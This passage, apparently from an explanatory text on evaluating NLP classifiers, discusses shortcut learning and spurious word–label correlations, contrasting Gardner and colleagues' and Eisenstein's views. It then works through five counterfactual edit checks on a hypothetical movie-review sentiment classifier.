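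Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected no effect, because the task measures sentiment words. Their results on toxic comments make this explanation doubtful. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, although insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. This figure is an upper limit for the insults alone, because the rewrites also removed other suspected patterns. The number of other clues left in the text may matter more than whether the removed words are part of what the task measures.

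A finding of no shortcuts applies only to the patterns tested. None of the ten IMDb patterns was a name or a genre, so the result would not show that the director classifier is free of shortcuts. The search used 5,000 examples. A name found in 0.3% of reviews would appear in about 15 of them, probably too few to pass the filter, yet actor names that rare misled the model that Eshuijs and colleagues trained. Topic and style are also hard to capture in a short program.

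A test can also miss an effect when the sample is small. One inference pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average but did not count as used, because there were only 27 rewritten texts. Another pattern counted as used even though its average effect was smaller, at 6.7 points.

### Is "amazing" a shortcut?

Both kinds of edit require someone to decide which words ought to matter. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single word should matter on its own. A competent reader judges "amazing" in context, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. If "amazing" alone predicts a positive label, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use it in praise, not how language expresses sentiment. For a test of language understanding, the paper therefore treats every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. With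 two labels, each word should occur equally often with both.

They also describe how such correlations arise. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the people building a dataset discard a share *r* of the negative texts that contain it and draw new texts instead. The probability that a text with "amazing" is positive is then 1/(2 − *r*), or 67% if they discard half. Collecting more data the same way doesn't remove the imbalance, and it makes even small imbalances detectable. With a threshold of two standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times must be at least 60% positive to stand out, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 51%.

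Gardner and colleagues concede that these correlations are useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for movie reviews. But they object to using accuracy on such data as evidence that a model understands how people express sentiment.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link between "pizza" and praise could also disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as criticism.

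Eisenstein separates whether a word predicts the label from whether changing it would change the label. Take four equally common sentences:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was great. | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't great. | Negative |
| The pizza was disappointing. | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing. | Positive |

Here "great" and "wasn't" each appear once with each label, so neither word alone predicts the label. Yet changing either word reverses the sentiment. A dataset can therefore satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition even though individual words still affect the sentiment. In real data the condition almost never holds, so Eisenstein concludes that people need knowledge of the task to say which correlations are harmful. For example, he says that a movie review's sentiment should not change with the identities of the actors.

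The two views disagree about which part of a review is "the right part". For Gardner and colleagues, it is the way the words combine, never "stale" or "cheat" alone. An explanation that highlights "stale" doesn't show that the classifier would notice a "not" in front of it. For Eisenstein, the right part includes any words whose replacement would change the correct label, so "stale" can belong to it and the director's name normally does not.

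Eisenstein's rule is more useful for deciding what to edit, but it doesn't always pick out one set of words. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers revised the same review, both had changed only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. Joshi and colleagues point out that names can carry sentiment too, as a film's title does when a reviewer says that another movie is on a similar level to *Titanic*.

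Gardner and colleagues derive, under strong assumptions, that edits remove correlations between single words and labels only if they reverse the label about half the time. The IMDb edits they examined always reversed the label, and single words predicted the labels about as well as before. Negating opinion words partly addresses this problem, because the word stays while the sentiment reverses.

### Five checks on one classifier

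Suppose a classifier scores 91% on 500 review-only inputs, 90% on full inputs and 50% on distractor-only inputs. Its developer says it detects sentiment. The tester edits all 500 reviews in five ways, and people who haven't seen the originals confirm the new labels. One review, labeled negative, is "In Lena Holm's new comedy, the jokes are stale and the ending is a cheat."

| Check | Edited review | Correct label | Supports the claim | Defeats the claim |
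|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the name | In Karl Moberg's new comedy, the jokes are stale and the ending is a cheat. | Negative | Answers almost never change | Answers often change with the name |
| Delete the opinion | This is Lena Holm's new comedy. | None; scored against "negative" | Accuracy is near 50% | Accuracy is far above 50% and answers also follow swapped names |
| Reverse the opinion words | In Lena Holm's new comedy, the jokes are fresh and the ending is a delight. | Positive | Both versions are right in most pairs | Most pairs get the same answer twice |
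| Negate the opinion words | In Lena Holm's new comedy, the jokes are never stale and the ending is no cheat. | Positive | Accuracy is close to 91% | Accuracy is well below 50% |
| Reword the opinion | In Lena Holm's new comedy, I saw every joke coming and felt robbed by the ending. | Negative | Answers rarely change | Many answers change |

A high score after deleting the opinion is weak evidence by itself, because a classifier may rely on a faint cue only when nothing better is left. The name swap shows whether it also relies on the cue when the opinion is present. The director classifier would fail both checks, because it would still score 62% with the opinions deleted, and it would change 200 of its 1,000 answers when unknown directors replaced the admired ones. It would also give the same answer to both versions of every reversed review.

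Suppose the developer's classifier changes 1% of its answers when the names change and 4% when the wording changes. It scores 52% with the opinions deleted, which is within the range expected from guessing. It scores 86% on the reversed reviews, so it is right on both versions in at least 77% of pairs. So far, the results support the claim.

However, the model scores 31% on the negated reviews. If it ignored negation, it would repeat its original answers and score 9%, so it responds to some negations. But it gets both versions right in at most 31% of pairs, which refutes the claim that it reads sentiment. The developer could still claim that it recognises opinion words and is not misled by the names tested.

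If the model had scored 88% on the negated reviews, the five results together would support the original claim for these kinds of wording. Sarcasm and any other suspected shortcut, such as genre, would each still need a separate set of reviews.
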